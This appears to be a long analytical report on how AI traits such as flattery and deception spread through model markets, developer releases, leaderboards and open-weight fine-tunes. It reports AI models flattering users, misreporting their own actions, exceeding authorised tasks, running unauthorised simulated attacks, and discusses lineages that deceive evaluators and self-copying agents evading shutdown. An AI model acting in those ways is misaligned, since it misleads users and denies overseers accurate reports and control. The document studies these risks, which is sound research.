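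Some firms leave part of the choice to software. Li and colleagues describe a rule for choosing which company's copy of a model should handle each request. It first excludes hosts that can't do the task, then weighs waiting time, cost, output speed and the risk of failure. For one model, Qwen3-32B, they calculate that using this rule would have cost 37.8 per cent less than using the official service directly. If a firm used a similar rule to choose between different models, flattery would not be a factor in the choice, but average flattery could still change because cheap or fast models might flatter more or less than others.

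### Correlated selection

In an earlier example, B gained users for its accuracy, and its flattery spread as a side effect. This is correlated selection, in which a trait spreads because it comes with another trait that people want. Flattery could plausibly accompany capability in AI. A developer that trains its model hard to earn users' approval may make it both more helpful and more flattering, and a developer with a large budget may do more of every kind of training.

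To separate the two effects, let c be a model's capability and fit the equation

w = a + b₁z + b₂c + error

by least squares, weighting each model by its starting share. Here w is the growth factor in share and z is the value trait, as before. The coefficient b₁ shows how growth changes with flattery between equally capable models, and b₂ shows how it changes with capability between equally flattering ones. The error is uncorrelated with z by construction, so taking the covariance of both sides with z gives:

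Cov(w, z) = b₁Var(z) + b₂Cov(c, z)

The b₁ term is direct selection on flattery. The b₂ term is correlated selection, which is zero if flattery and capability are unrelated or if users don't care about capability.

The table shows four invented assistants, with capability measured as the fraction of a set of tasks that each one completes.

| Assistant | Starting share | Ending share | Growth factor | Flattery | Capability |
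|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 25% | 19% | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| L | 25% | 28% | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| M | 25% | 22% | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| N | 25% | 31% | 1.24 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

1. Average flattery starts at 0.35. The products that make up the covariance are 0.036, −0.006, −0.006 and 0.036, and their average is 0.015. Selection therefore raises average flattery from 35 to 36.5 per cent.
2. L flatters 0.1 more than K, is 0.2 more capable and has a growth factor 0.36 higher. M flatters 0.1 more than L, is 0.1 less capable and has a growth factor 0.24 lower. The only coefficients that fit both comparisons are b₁ = −0.4 and b₂ = 2, and they fit N too.
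3. The variance of flattery is 0.0125, so direct selection contributes −0.4 × 0.0125, or −0.005.
4. The covariance of capability with flattery is 0.010, so correlated selection contributes 2 × 0.010, or 0.020.

Flattery spreads in this market although users dislike it, because the most capable assistant also flatters most. Between two equally capable assistants, users favour the one that flatters less. An analyst who left out capability would find that each extra 0.1 of flattery is associated with a growth factor 0.12 higher, and would wrongly conclude that users like flattery.

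The effect of a limit depends on which of the two is at work, although the objection to limits doesn't, because it requires only that choices correlate with value traits. If somebody fine-tuned N to flatter as little as K while remaining just as capable, the same coefficients would give the variant a growth factor of about 1.36, higher than N's, before the shares are rescaled to add up to 1. The variant would lower average flattery, but a limit would keep it out if it were unsanctioned. A fine-tune of N that was equally capable and more flattering would grow more slowly than N. If b₁ were positive, as the experiment with three AIs suggests it might be, the more flattering fine-tune would have the advantage and the limit would be more useful. Anyone who proposes a limit for a particular trait therefore needs to know at least the sign of b₁.

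### Too few models for a firm estimate

Real data would not fit so exactly, and they contain fewer independent cases than the number of models listed. A standard measure of concentration, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is the sum of the squared market shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally sized competitors that would make a market equally concentrated. In the latest figures from Borri and colleagues, that number is about 30 models when shares are measured by tokens. When shares are measured by spending, it is about 10 models, or only 3 developers.

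The number of developers arguably matters more than the number of versions, because versions from the same developer share training methods and many habits. To separate the effect of flattery from those of capability, price, speed, brand and interface quality, an analyst would have only a handful of nearly independent cases. With data from a single period, many sets of coefficients would fit about equally well.

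Data from more periods would help, especially if a model's conduct changed while its price and capability stayed about the same, as when OpenAI released an unusually flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew it within days. A longer-lasting change would show more about which users leave. The best evidence would come from a trial in which a developer randomly gave some users a less flattering version and recorded how much each group used the model over several months. This would estimate b₁ directly, since capability would be the same in both groups.

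### The missing records

None of these studies reports both usage shares and trait scores for the same versions. Aubakirova and colleagues worked without the text of any request or reply. They relied on software that sorted about 0.25 per cent of prompts and responses into subjects such as programming or translation, so their data can't show how often a model flattered anyone. The experiments on flattery measure preferences but don't follow a market.

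Trait scores for the main models would be easier to produce, since a researcher can give each one the same test. The experiment in which Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini differed in cooperation shows that such comparisons are feasible, though those models are now old. A score is useful only if it matches what users experience. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* points out that many tests of sycophancy use fixed prompts or simulated conversations. Its own design is a better template because the researchers tested the same AI personas on benchmarks and with randomly assigned participants.

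An open-weight model's name also isn't enough to identify what a customer gets. Li and colleagues list differences between hosts, including added safety filters and quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save memory). Either could change how often a model refuses or makes mistakes. Applying a score from the developer's own service to every host would therefore add an unknown error to z. Analysts should test the services people use and repeat the tests whenever a host changes its set-up.

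For consumer assistants, the most important missing figures are each version's share of users and tasks within the large chat apps, and the number of people who leave after the assistant's behavior changes. The developers have these records and could publish monthly shares by version without revealing any conversations. Outside researchers could score each version's traits.

Surveys could also measure how much people will pay for better conduct. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* gave each respondent six choices between hypothetical subscriptions that differed in monthly price, whether staff read conversations, whether the company trained on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. It then estimated the dollar value of each feature by comparing the feature's effect on choice with the effect of price. A similar survey could include how often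 each assistant hides its own mistakes. This would show whether buyers care about concealment when they are told about it, as they rarely are in an ordinary market.

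## Measuring what developers' new versions add

For each new version, a developer typically trains and tests several candidates and releases one, so some selection happens before customers can choose. Deployment shares show only the result of this earlier selection, a transmission change between the old version and the new one.

### From candidates to a release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. Staff start with a base model already trained on a large body of text, and train it further on ideal answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, and another whether users like it. The weight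 the company gives each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

Teams often test small changes to training separately, then combine them into one candidate. The company runs the candidate through fixed sets of questions and safety tests, and experienced staff talk to it. If it still looks promising, the company gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares it with the current version by ratings, direct preferences and patterns of use.

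*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers usually end up with more than one final candidate. The candidates tend to be about equally good overall but better at different tasks, so a clear lead on a public leaderboard can determine which one a developer chooses.

A's update in the three-assistant example shows how much can depend on that choice. The update raised the share of A's replies that flattered from 20 to 25 per cent. Suppose its developer had trained four candidates, which flattered in 19, 21, 23 and 25 per cent of replies, and released the one that test users liked best. The candidates' average is 22 per cent, so training added two points and the choice among candidates added three. A ended the year with 45 per cent of use, so training raised average flattery across the market by 0.9 points and the choice raised it by 1.35. If the developer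 had released the least flattering candidate instead, the update would have lowered the market average by 0.45 points.

Outsiders see only the version the developer releases. They can measure the five-point difference but can't tell how much of it came from training and how much from the choice of which version to release.

### How often new versions arrive

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single index of capability. In 2026 it counted how often the top model had changed. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

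The count includes changes of leader even when the rise in the estimated score was within the margin of error, so a stricter rule would make some leads longer. It also leaves out releases that never reached the top. Epoch AI's list of models shows that one company, Anthropic, released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and versions 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 by the end of May 2026, an average of 74 days apart.

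Frequent releases shift a value trait a long way only if most of the changes go in the same direction. Suppose a developer releases five versions in a year, all its users move to each one, and each version scores two points higher or lower on flattery than the last. If every change goes the same way, flattery shifts by ten points. If the direction is random, increases and decreases partly cancel, and the typical shift is 2 × √5, about 4.5 points. Independent changes at different companies also partly cancel, so with three equally large developers releasing at this pace, the typical shift in the market's average would be 4.5/√3, about 2.6 points.

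A pressure that all developers share, such as the wish to please users, would undo this cancelling and move the shift back towards ten points.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of each user and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

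OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Thumbs-up ratings can favour agreeable answers, and in some cases memory made the problem worse. The new version flattered people more, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Each change had looked beneficial in its own test. The combined model did well on most of the fixed question sets, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process. The company gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update, but decided within days that this had been a mistake. On the Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On the Monday it began restoring the earlier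 version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Users' approval influenced this version twice before release, first as a reward in training and then as a reason to launch. The A/B test shows that people can like a more sycophantic model in a short trial, but it compared whole versions, so it can't show whether they liked the sycophancy itself. A limit on unsanctioned variants would have made no difference, because OpenAI built, tested and approved the update.

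The withdrawal supports leaving developers in charge of their own versions. OpenAI reversed the change for all its users in less than a week, much faster than customers could have by switching assistants one at a time. However, the increase in sycophancy was large enough for the company to notice over a weekend. OpenAI published no flattery rates for the two versions, so nobody can work out how much the update added to the average while it lasted.

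The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. Until then, it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model, which determines its rank. Singh and colleagues examined two million of these comparisons, along with other records, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

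"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena let a few developers test many unreleased variants in private and publish only the best score. It identified 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and ten from Google in the same period. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images.

Part of the advantage is luck. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they submitted two identical copies of one of its models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them, although the margins of error overlapped. Two different candidates for a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. On the site's scale, a model with a 38-point lead would be expected to win about 55 per cent of contests, so a slight preference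 among voters could determine which candidate a developer releases.

Luck can raise a model's rank without changing how it behaves, but candidates also differ in real ways, so a developer that tests more of them can expect its best one to please voters more. The size of this gain is uncertain. Simulations by Singh and colleagues put it at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. These differences affect customers only if they get the variant that won, and Singh and colleagues point out that the leaderboard version may differ from the one a developer offers them.

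Private testing also gives a developer data for training its next model. When the researchers put three variants on the site instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. To measure the effect of such data, they fine-tuned models with the same training budget but different proportions of data from Chatbot Arena. On ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the site's rankings, the win rate was 23.5 per cent with no Chatbot Arena data and 49.9 per cent when those data made up 70 per cent of the mix. The benefits for other tasks were limited.

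So training on one audience's data can double a model's success with that audience without making it much better in general. The experiment did not measure flattery or deception. The models may have won by learning to please voters or by getting better at the kinds of questions voters ask.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the site permanently publish every score and cap the number of private variants, for example at three per developer at a time. The cap would also limit the supply of variants, but it would apply to candidates for approved versions, which a limit on unsanctioned variants does not affect.

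### A version that failed its tests

Tests before release can also select against bad conduct. In late September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in testing than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, and that major developers rarely shelve a model on safety grounds.

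Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had also improved on "model laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk that the model would continue without permission. If the same training produces both traits, a developer that picks candidates only for finishing long tasks will also tend to pick ones that exceed their instructions. This correlated selection would happen among candidates, before customers can choose between them.

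OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts, but it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. By 2026 it was measuring the relevant conduct before launch and was willing to act on the results. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor, also describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company uses it internally. But the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra came during a period of unusual scrutiny, two months after OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, so this single case is weak evidence of how developers handle an ordinary release.

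The press reports compare GPT-6.1 Astra with the version before it, and that comparison alone could miss a slow change. Suppose each new version of an agent conceals its errors 1.5 points more often than the last, and the developer's test can detect only differences of two points or more. Ten versions in a row would pass, while concealment rose by 15 points. If the developer also compared every candidate with a fixed early version, it would detect the rise by the second release.

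OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as better at complex professional work but gives no results from the two evaluations its predecessor failed. The delay certainly kept one more deceptive version from customers, but its effect on the next version remains unclear.

### One trait across successive versions

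To measure what new versions add, researchers would ideally run the same test under the same conditions on every version a developer has released. Comparisons of recent OpenAI models cover only two or three versions, and their results are mixed.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other systems rely on. Mint reports that GPT-6 Astra was more likely to carry out such an attack without authorisation than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the rates as 29.2 per cent of runs for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly harder than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring its safety rules.

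| Trait | Versions compared | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised attacks in simulation | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Worse, from 6.3 to 29.2 per cent |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Better |
| Accurate reports of its own actions | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Worse, and OpenAI withheld the release |

The earlier experiment that let people choose between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 suggested that newer models had become more appealing without becoming more sycophantic.

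A rise of 22.9 points would be a very large transmission change, but it probably overstates what customers experienced, because AISI tested the model before release with OpenAI's filters for cyber misuse switched off. The figure also counts only completed attacks, so a more capable successor could score higher without being more inclined to attack. Counting attempts as well would help separate inclination from skill.

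The results are mixed, so it is hard to say in general whether approved versions improve or worsen conduct. An analyst has to assess each trait separately, since a developer's progress in preventing jailbreaks is not evidence that its agents stay within their instructions.

### When AIs design their successors

In all these cases, people decided how to train the next version. Harris studies what could happen if AIs designed their own successors. In his model, people decide how much computing power goes to each AI's descendants, and this allocation is the AI's fitness, f. People have no control over the designs. Each AI has fixed probabilities, Q, of producing particular successors, and those probabilities depend only on its own program. The population changes in three steps each generation:

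1. Multiply each AI's share of the population by its fitness.
2. Divide the result among the successors it might design, in proportion to Q.
3. Rescale the new shares so that they add up to 1.

Fisher's guarantee that average fitness never falls does not hold when successors can differ greatly from their parents. In Harris's simplest example, each AI designs one successor, which is less fit than its parent. People can respond by providing less computing power, but they have no better AI to give it to.

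An AI's long-run success depends on the fitness of its descendants. Suppose P has a fitness of 2 and all its descendants have 0.5, while R has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have 1.5. Evaluators who tested only P and R themselves would favor P, and after one generation P's lineage is twice as large as R's. After five, R's lineage is about 40 times as large as P's. Harris calls a lineage's long-run average growth per generation its lineage exponent, which is 0.5 for P and 1.5 for R.

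He proves that average fitness does rise to the highest reachable level if two conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper bound, and every AI must have at least a fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and makes only more locked copies. He calls the second condition η-locking.

For example, if fitness can't exceed 2 and a tenth of unlocked AIs' offspring become locked (η = 0.1), the unlocked group can multiply by at most 1.8 each generation. Locked copies of an AI with a fitness of 1.95 multiply by 1.95, so locked copies take over the population, and the fittest of them come to dominate. In practice, keeping an earlier version also protects a developer if the new one turns out badly. OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update because it still had the earlier version.

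High fitness means only that people keep giving an AI resources. Harris supposes that fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the AI's evaluators. If the two parts can vary independently and both conditions hold, evolution pushes both to their maximum. Suppose capability can contribute up to 5 and deception up to 2. A fully capable lineage then multiplies by 5 each generation if it is honest and by 7 if it is fully deceptive. If two such lineages start out the same size, the deceptive one is about 29 times as large after ten generations.

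This result depends on deception giving a lineage an advantage. Suppose evaluators check each copy separately and give nothing to any copy they catch deceiving them. If they catch a fraction p, the deceptive lineage multiplies by 7 × (1 − p) on average, so it outgrows the honest lineage only when p is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of catching deception and refusing to reward it, though nobody knows how much deception such tests miss.

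Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, so that AIs gain nothing by deceiving human judges. He concedes that AIs might still find ways to score well without doing what people wanted. Such criteria also wouldn't penalise deception. An AI that solved every coding task but misreported how it did so would keep its full score.

The model doesn't allow for AIs that merge, reuse one another's code, communicate or adjust their designs to what people do. It also gives no time scale for its long-run results. Its main premise doesn't fit today's developers either, since OpenAI can change how it trains the next version as well as withhold resources from a bad one. The premise may become more realistic, however. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI, and InfoCity's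 *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it is the company's first public model with that rating.

In Harris's model, a developer could approve every successor, and a limit that exempts approved versions would then affect none of them. The limit would matter if agents could deploy their own successors without approval, and it would be most valuable for successors that no human evaluator had checked.

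### What an exemption leaves in place

In the example of A, B and C, a perfect limit on unsanctioned variants would remove only 0.3 points, or about 7 per cent, of the year's 4.55-point rise in average flattery. A's approved update accounted for 2.25 points, about half the total rise, and selection accounted for the other 2.

The limit could do more if developers copy outsiders. Suppose A's developer copied a flattering fine-tune because it was popular, and that this accounted for 0.9 of the update's 2.25 points. Blocking the fine-tune early enough would have prevented those 0.9 points as well as the variants' own 0.3, leaving 74 per cent of the rise. To test for this, researchers would need to know whether developers' updates tend to follow popular variants, and whether developers would have made the same changes anyway.

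Reporting a limit's effect as a percentage of the total rise becomes misleading when approved versions improve. If A's update had cut its flattery by five points instead of raising it, the update would have lowered the average by 2.25 points, and the year's total rise would have been only 0.05 points. Blocking the variants would have turned that rise into a fall of 0.25 points. The limit would have removed 600% of the rise, although its effect would still have been 0.3 points. Analysts should therefore report the effect of a limit in points, alongside the contribution of approved versions.

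The GPT-4o update is the real case most similar to A's, and the exemption would have left the whole increase in place. The fraction the exemption would leave across the whole market is unknown and depends partly on how strictly developers test their own releases. If A's developer had held flattery constant, the year's rise would have been 2.3 points, and the same limit would have removed 13 per cent of it instead of 7 per cent.

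## Measuring what unsanctioned variants add

In the market of A, B and C, unsanctioned variants added 0.3 points to average flattery. This figure is their share of use multiplied by how much more they flattered than their parents did. For real models, researchers have to measure both the share of use and the difference in conduct. Most published statistics instead count how many variants exist, which is a poor substitute because fine-tunes that nobody runs don't change the average.

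### What counts as unsanctioned

Suppose a developer publishes a model under a licence that lets anyone modify it, and a hobbyist fine-tunes it to flatter users more, without the developer ever seeing the result. The fine-tuned model is sanctioned if approval means permission to modify, but unsanctioned if the limit requires someone to review each model before release.

A rule requiring review would cover a large number of public fine-tunes that licences permit. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that permissive licences, especially Apache 2.0 and MIT, made up over 60 per cent of reported licences. Hugging Face (2026), in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, counts more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family alone.

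A limit could instead cover only variants that break their parent's licence, but licences often change within a family. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of a parent and a model made from it, and found that the licences differed in 15 per cent. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a modified model to include the same agreement, which restricts some uses. Gemma derivatives with a different licence most often have Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such restrictions. Other licence changes may be lawful, so the 15 per cent is not a count of breaches.

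A variant could also count as unsanctioned if its safety training has been removed. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, counted 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face and 8,164 repackaged copies, which can stay available after the original disappears. A permissive licence may allow such a model, so a rule about licences and a rule about safety training would cover different variants.

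The boundary affects both the share of use and the gap, so both figures have to describe the same class of models. Suppose modified models have 10 per cent of all use. Nine tenths of that goes to business tools that flatter as much as their parents, and the rest goes to companion chatbots that flatter 0.4 more. Counting every modified model gives a 10 per cent share and an average gap of 0.04, while counting only the chatbots gives a 1 per cent share and a gap of 0.4. Either way, modified models add 0.004, or 0.4 points. But multiplying the 10 per cent share by the chatbots' gap gives 4 points, which is ten times too high.

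### Family trees on Hugging Face

Many models on Hugging Face are listed with the model they came from, so Laufer and colleagues could draw family trees. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 contained 147 models and spanned five generations. Of the 18 models made directly from the original, 13 were quantized copies and five were fine-tunes. Only two of those fine-tunes had descendants.

The total number of variants depends heavily on the counting rules. Hugging Face counts 113,000 variants of Qwen, or over 200,000 if it includes every model tagged with the name. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report of 151,448 derivatives, with 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of 2026. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) excludes repackaged copies and models with five or fewer downloads, but spam still distorted its count for June 2024.

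Lambert and Brand also found that people increasingly build on the same model family, Qwen, whose share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Any tendency in an approved Qwen release could therefore pass to most new fine-tunes. Limiting fine-tuning would reduce the number of models that inherit the tendency but would not remove it from the original release.

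Laufer and colleagues compared models' metadata, such as tags for licence, language and task, to see which traits change from parent to descendant. Two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern, so people who fine-tune models seem to make similar changes. Licences tended to become more permissive, and 84 per cent of the changes fitted a single ordering of licences. Fine-tunes also supported fewer languages and shifted strongly towards English, and the stated task changed in 23 per cent of cases.

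Changes in a shared direction add up, as they do with developers' updates. But the metadata describe what a model is for and who may use it, so they can't show whether fine-tunes also become more flattering or deceptive. Documentation is also of limited help, because a descendant's is on average only about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 per cent of derivative models have documentation labelled as automatically generated. Researchers would often have to test a fine-tune to learn how its behaviour had changed.

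### How much use modified models get

Most models on Hugging Face are rarely downloaded. theCUBE Research reports that the site had 2.96 million models by August 2026, and that about 85.6 per cent of them had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. 1.5 per cent of the models accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads.

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. They found that 49.6 per cent of all downloads went to the 2,875 models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. Hugging Face's 2026 report attributes the same percentage to only 200 models, apparently a misreading of this result.

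Modified models can be popular, however. Longpre and colleagues also recorded how developers had made the most downloaded models. In 2025, 8.8 per cent of downloads went to models made with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights, and 6.5 per cent to models made with instruction fine-tuning, which uses examples of instructions and good responses. Quantized models received 12.2 per cent, up from 3.8 per cent in 2024. The share going to merged models fell from 3.8 per cent in 2023 to 1.3 per cent in 2025.

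None of these figures measures the share of unsanctioned variants, because developers also publish their own fine-tunes. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the most downloaded model of its size in Lambert and Brand's list. The downloads also include image generators and models that classify text or pictures. Text generators received about a fifth of the downloads in 2025, so we can infer little about assistants from these figures.

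Repackaging also complicates the count. In Longpre and colleagues' data, three groups that mainly convert other people's models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22 per cent of recent downloads. A converted copy may answer almost exactly like the original. Counting such copies as variants would raise the variants' share of use but lower their average difference from the originals.

Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. A company can download a model once and use it to generate millions of replies, while an automated software test may download the same model every day. By August 2025, Meta's models had dropped out of the ten most used open-weight models on OpenRouter, though Meta still ranked second in total downloads in March 2026. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, by contrast, rose from nothing to 27.2 per cent of the tokens handled by OpenRouter's leading open models within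 about a month, without a matching rise in downloads. Lambert and Brand nevertheless find that downloads and other measures of use show the same broad trends.

OpenRouter's records also give some indication of how much hosted use a modified model can attract. TNGTech, a German firm known for merging DeepSeek's models, supplied 1.13 trillion of the 33.8 trillion tokens that Aubakirova and colleagues list for the ten leading open-weight developers. That is about 3 per cent of the ten developers' tokens, or roughly 1 per cent of all OpenRouter traffic. DeepSeek's licence permits merges, so TNGTech's would count as unsanctioned only under a rule that required review.

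As a rough illustration, suppose outsiders' fine-tunes made up 15 per cent of open-weight use, and open-weight models made up a third of all use, as they did on OpenRouter in late 2025. The fine-tunes would then make up about 5 per cent of all use. The 15 per cent is about the total for the two kinds of fine-tuning in 2025, if no model used both. The share among consumer assistants is probably much lower, because the largest chat apps run closed models. But a count based on public records also misses fine-tunes that firms keep private, and it can't show how much people use models on their own computers.

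With a 5 per cent share, variants of A, B and C could not add as much flattery as the 4.25 points that came from selection and A's approved update. To match that, their flattery rate would have to be about 85 percentage points higher than their parents'. Even A, the least flattering parent, flatters in at least 20 per cent of its replies, so the rate could rise by at most 80 points. The variants could still add a substantial amount if they flattered much more often than their parents, and experiments on another trait have produced very large increases in single models.

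### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. The models then behaved badly on requests unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because the training examples do not directly teach the wider misconduct.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the effects of fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. The variant therefore differed from its parent by about 41 percentage points on one trait and 10 on the other, so an analyst can't use one figure for every kind of conduct.

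Later work found that the effect is common but varies a great deal. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that it appears across model families, sizes and training methods. It can occur even when developers train only a very small adapter, a set of extra weights that modifies how the original model works. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage was uneven across test questions and that they could partly predict its pattern from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. If that method works for other kinds of training, developers could identify the requests on which a fine-tune is most likely to go wrong before anyone makes the fine-tune.

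Another experiment suggests that the potential for harm was already present in the parent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that accompanies the misconduct. After ordinary narrow fine-tuning, 27.7 per cent of answers were misaligned. Blocking those directions throughout training reduced the rate to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the same activity to a model that had not been fine-tuned also made it misbehave.

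These results support the case for a limit in one respect, since a person with a small, narrow dataset can change a model's behavior far more than a typical update does, perhaps without meaning to. They also suggest an alternative, in which a fine-tuning service blocks the harmful directions during training but still lets customers modify models. However, someone working outside the rules could skip that step.

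The experiments don't show how far ordinary fine-tunes depart from their parents, because the researchers chose training data that would cause harm. If outsiders' fine-tunes made up 5 per cent of use and each had a rate of misaligned answers 40.7 points above its parent's, they would add about 2 points to the average rate. If only one hundredth of that use went to such fine-tunes and the rest behaved like their parents, they would add about 0.02 points. Evidence is missing on how these gaps are distributed among the variants that people use.

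*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* offers a suitable way to measure what a variant adds. Its benchmark measures the change from parent to fine-tune on eight kinds of misconduct, whereas many safety tests score only the finished fine-tune and so attribute its parent's faults to the person who modified it. The benchmark pairs each harmful training set with a harmless one to separate the effect of the harmful material from that of fine-tuning in general. It also reports losses in capability and coherence, since a model that has become worse at everything can look misaligned.

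Researchers could estimate what unsanctioned variants add by sampling public fine-tunes in proportion to their use and running the same tests on each one and its parent model. If every fine-tune were equally likely to be chosen, the sample would consist mostly of models with almost no users.

### When a small share misleads

Multiplying share by gap estimates only the current effect of unsanctioned variants. An advocate of limits could reply that the danger comes from a rare variant that spreads by itself. An ordinary fine-tune gains use only when people choose it, but an agent that could obtain computing power and start copies of itself would spread whether or not people chose it.

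The difference in speed could be very large. A fine-tune that started with one user and gained 5 per cent more each week would take about five and a half years to reach a million users. If an agent's copies doubled every week, one copy would become more than a million in 20 weeks. For most of that time, the copies would look like a negligible share of all running models.

Deployment share, whether measured by users or by tasks, might miss some unsanctioned variants entirely. An agent that copied itself from one computer to another might cause harm while having no users and doing no tasks for anyone. To detect it, analysts would need to count its running copies or measure the computing power they use.

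This argument supports an early limit, because recalling copies is much harder than refusing a release. But doubling every week could not last, because each copy needs a computer, and its owner can shut the copy down. If owners found and removed half the copies each week, the number would stop growing, and it would shrink if they removed more. The argument also applies beyond unsanctioned variants. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on OpenAI's own models, so a limit on outsiders' fine-tunes would not have applied to them.

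### Rana and Singh's five properties

An analyst therefore needs a way to recognise systems for which the present share is a poor guide. Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" for the whole agent system. It covers five properties, which the table shows for two hypothetical systems.

| Property | What it includes | Fine-tune that only answers text | Agent that can rent computers |
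|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | Copying itself or starting new instances | No, people copy it | Yes |
| Heritable persistence | Prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies that last | Yes, in its weights | Yes, in its memory and code |
| Variation | Rewriting, fine-tuning, merging, making tools or self-modification | Yes, when people modify it | Yes, when it changes its own tools |
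| Selection pressure | Rewards, benchmarks, engagement, market success, survival or evasion | Yes, users choose it or drop it | Yes, copies that evade shutdown last longer |
| Access to its surroundings | Browsers, command lines, cloud services, robots or institutional workflows | No | Yes |

The text-only fine-tune could spread a bad trait, but it depends on people to copy and run it. The agent has all five properties and could keep evolving without people. Rana and Singh want assessors to ask whether a system contains a working evolutionary loop. A single property is not enough, since almost every commercial product faces market selection and many ordinary assistants store memories.

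A count of fine-tunes on Hugging Face would miss agents whose prompts and memory vary while their weights stay fixed. Rana and Singh describe a research system of this kind, Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run.

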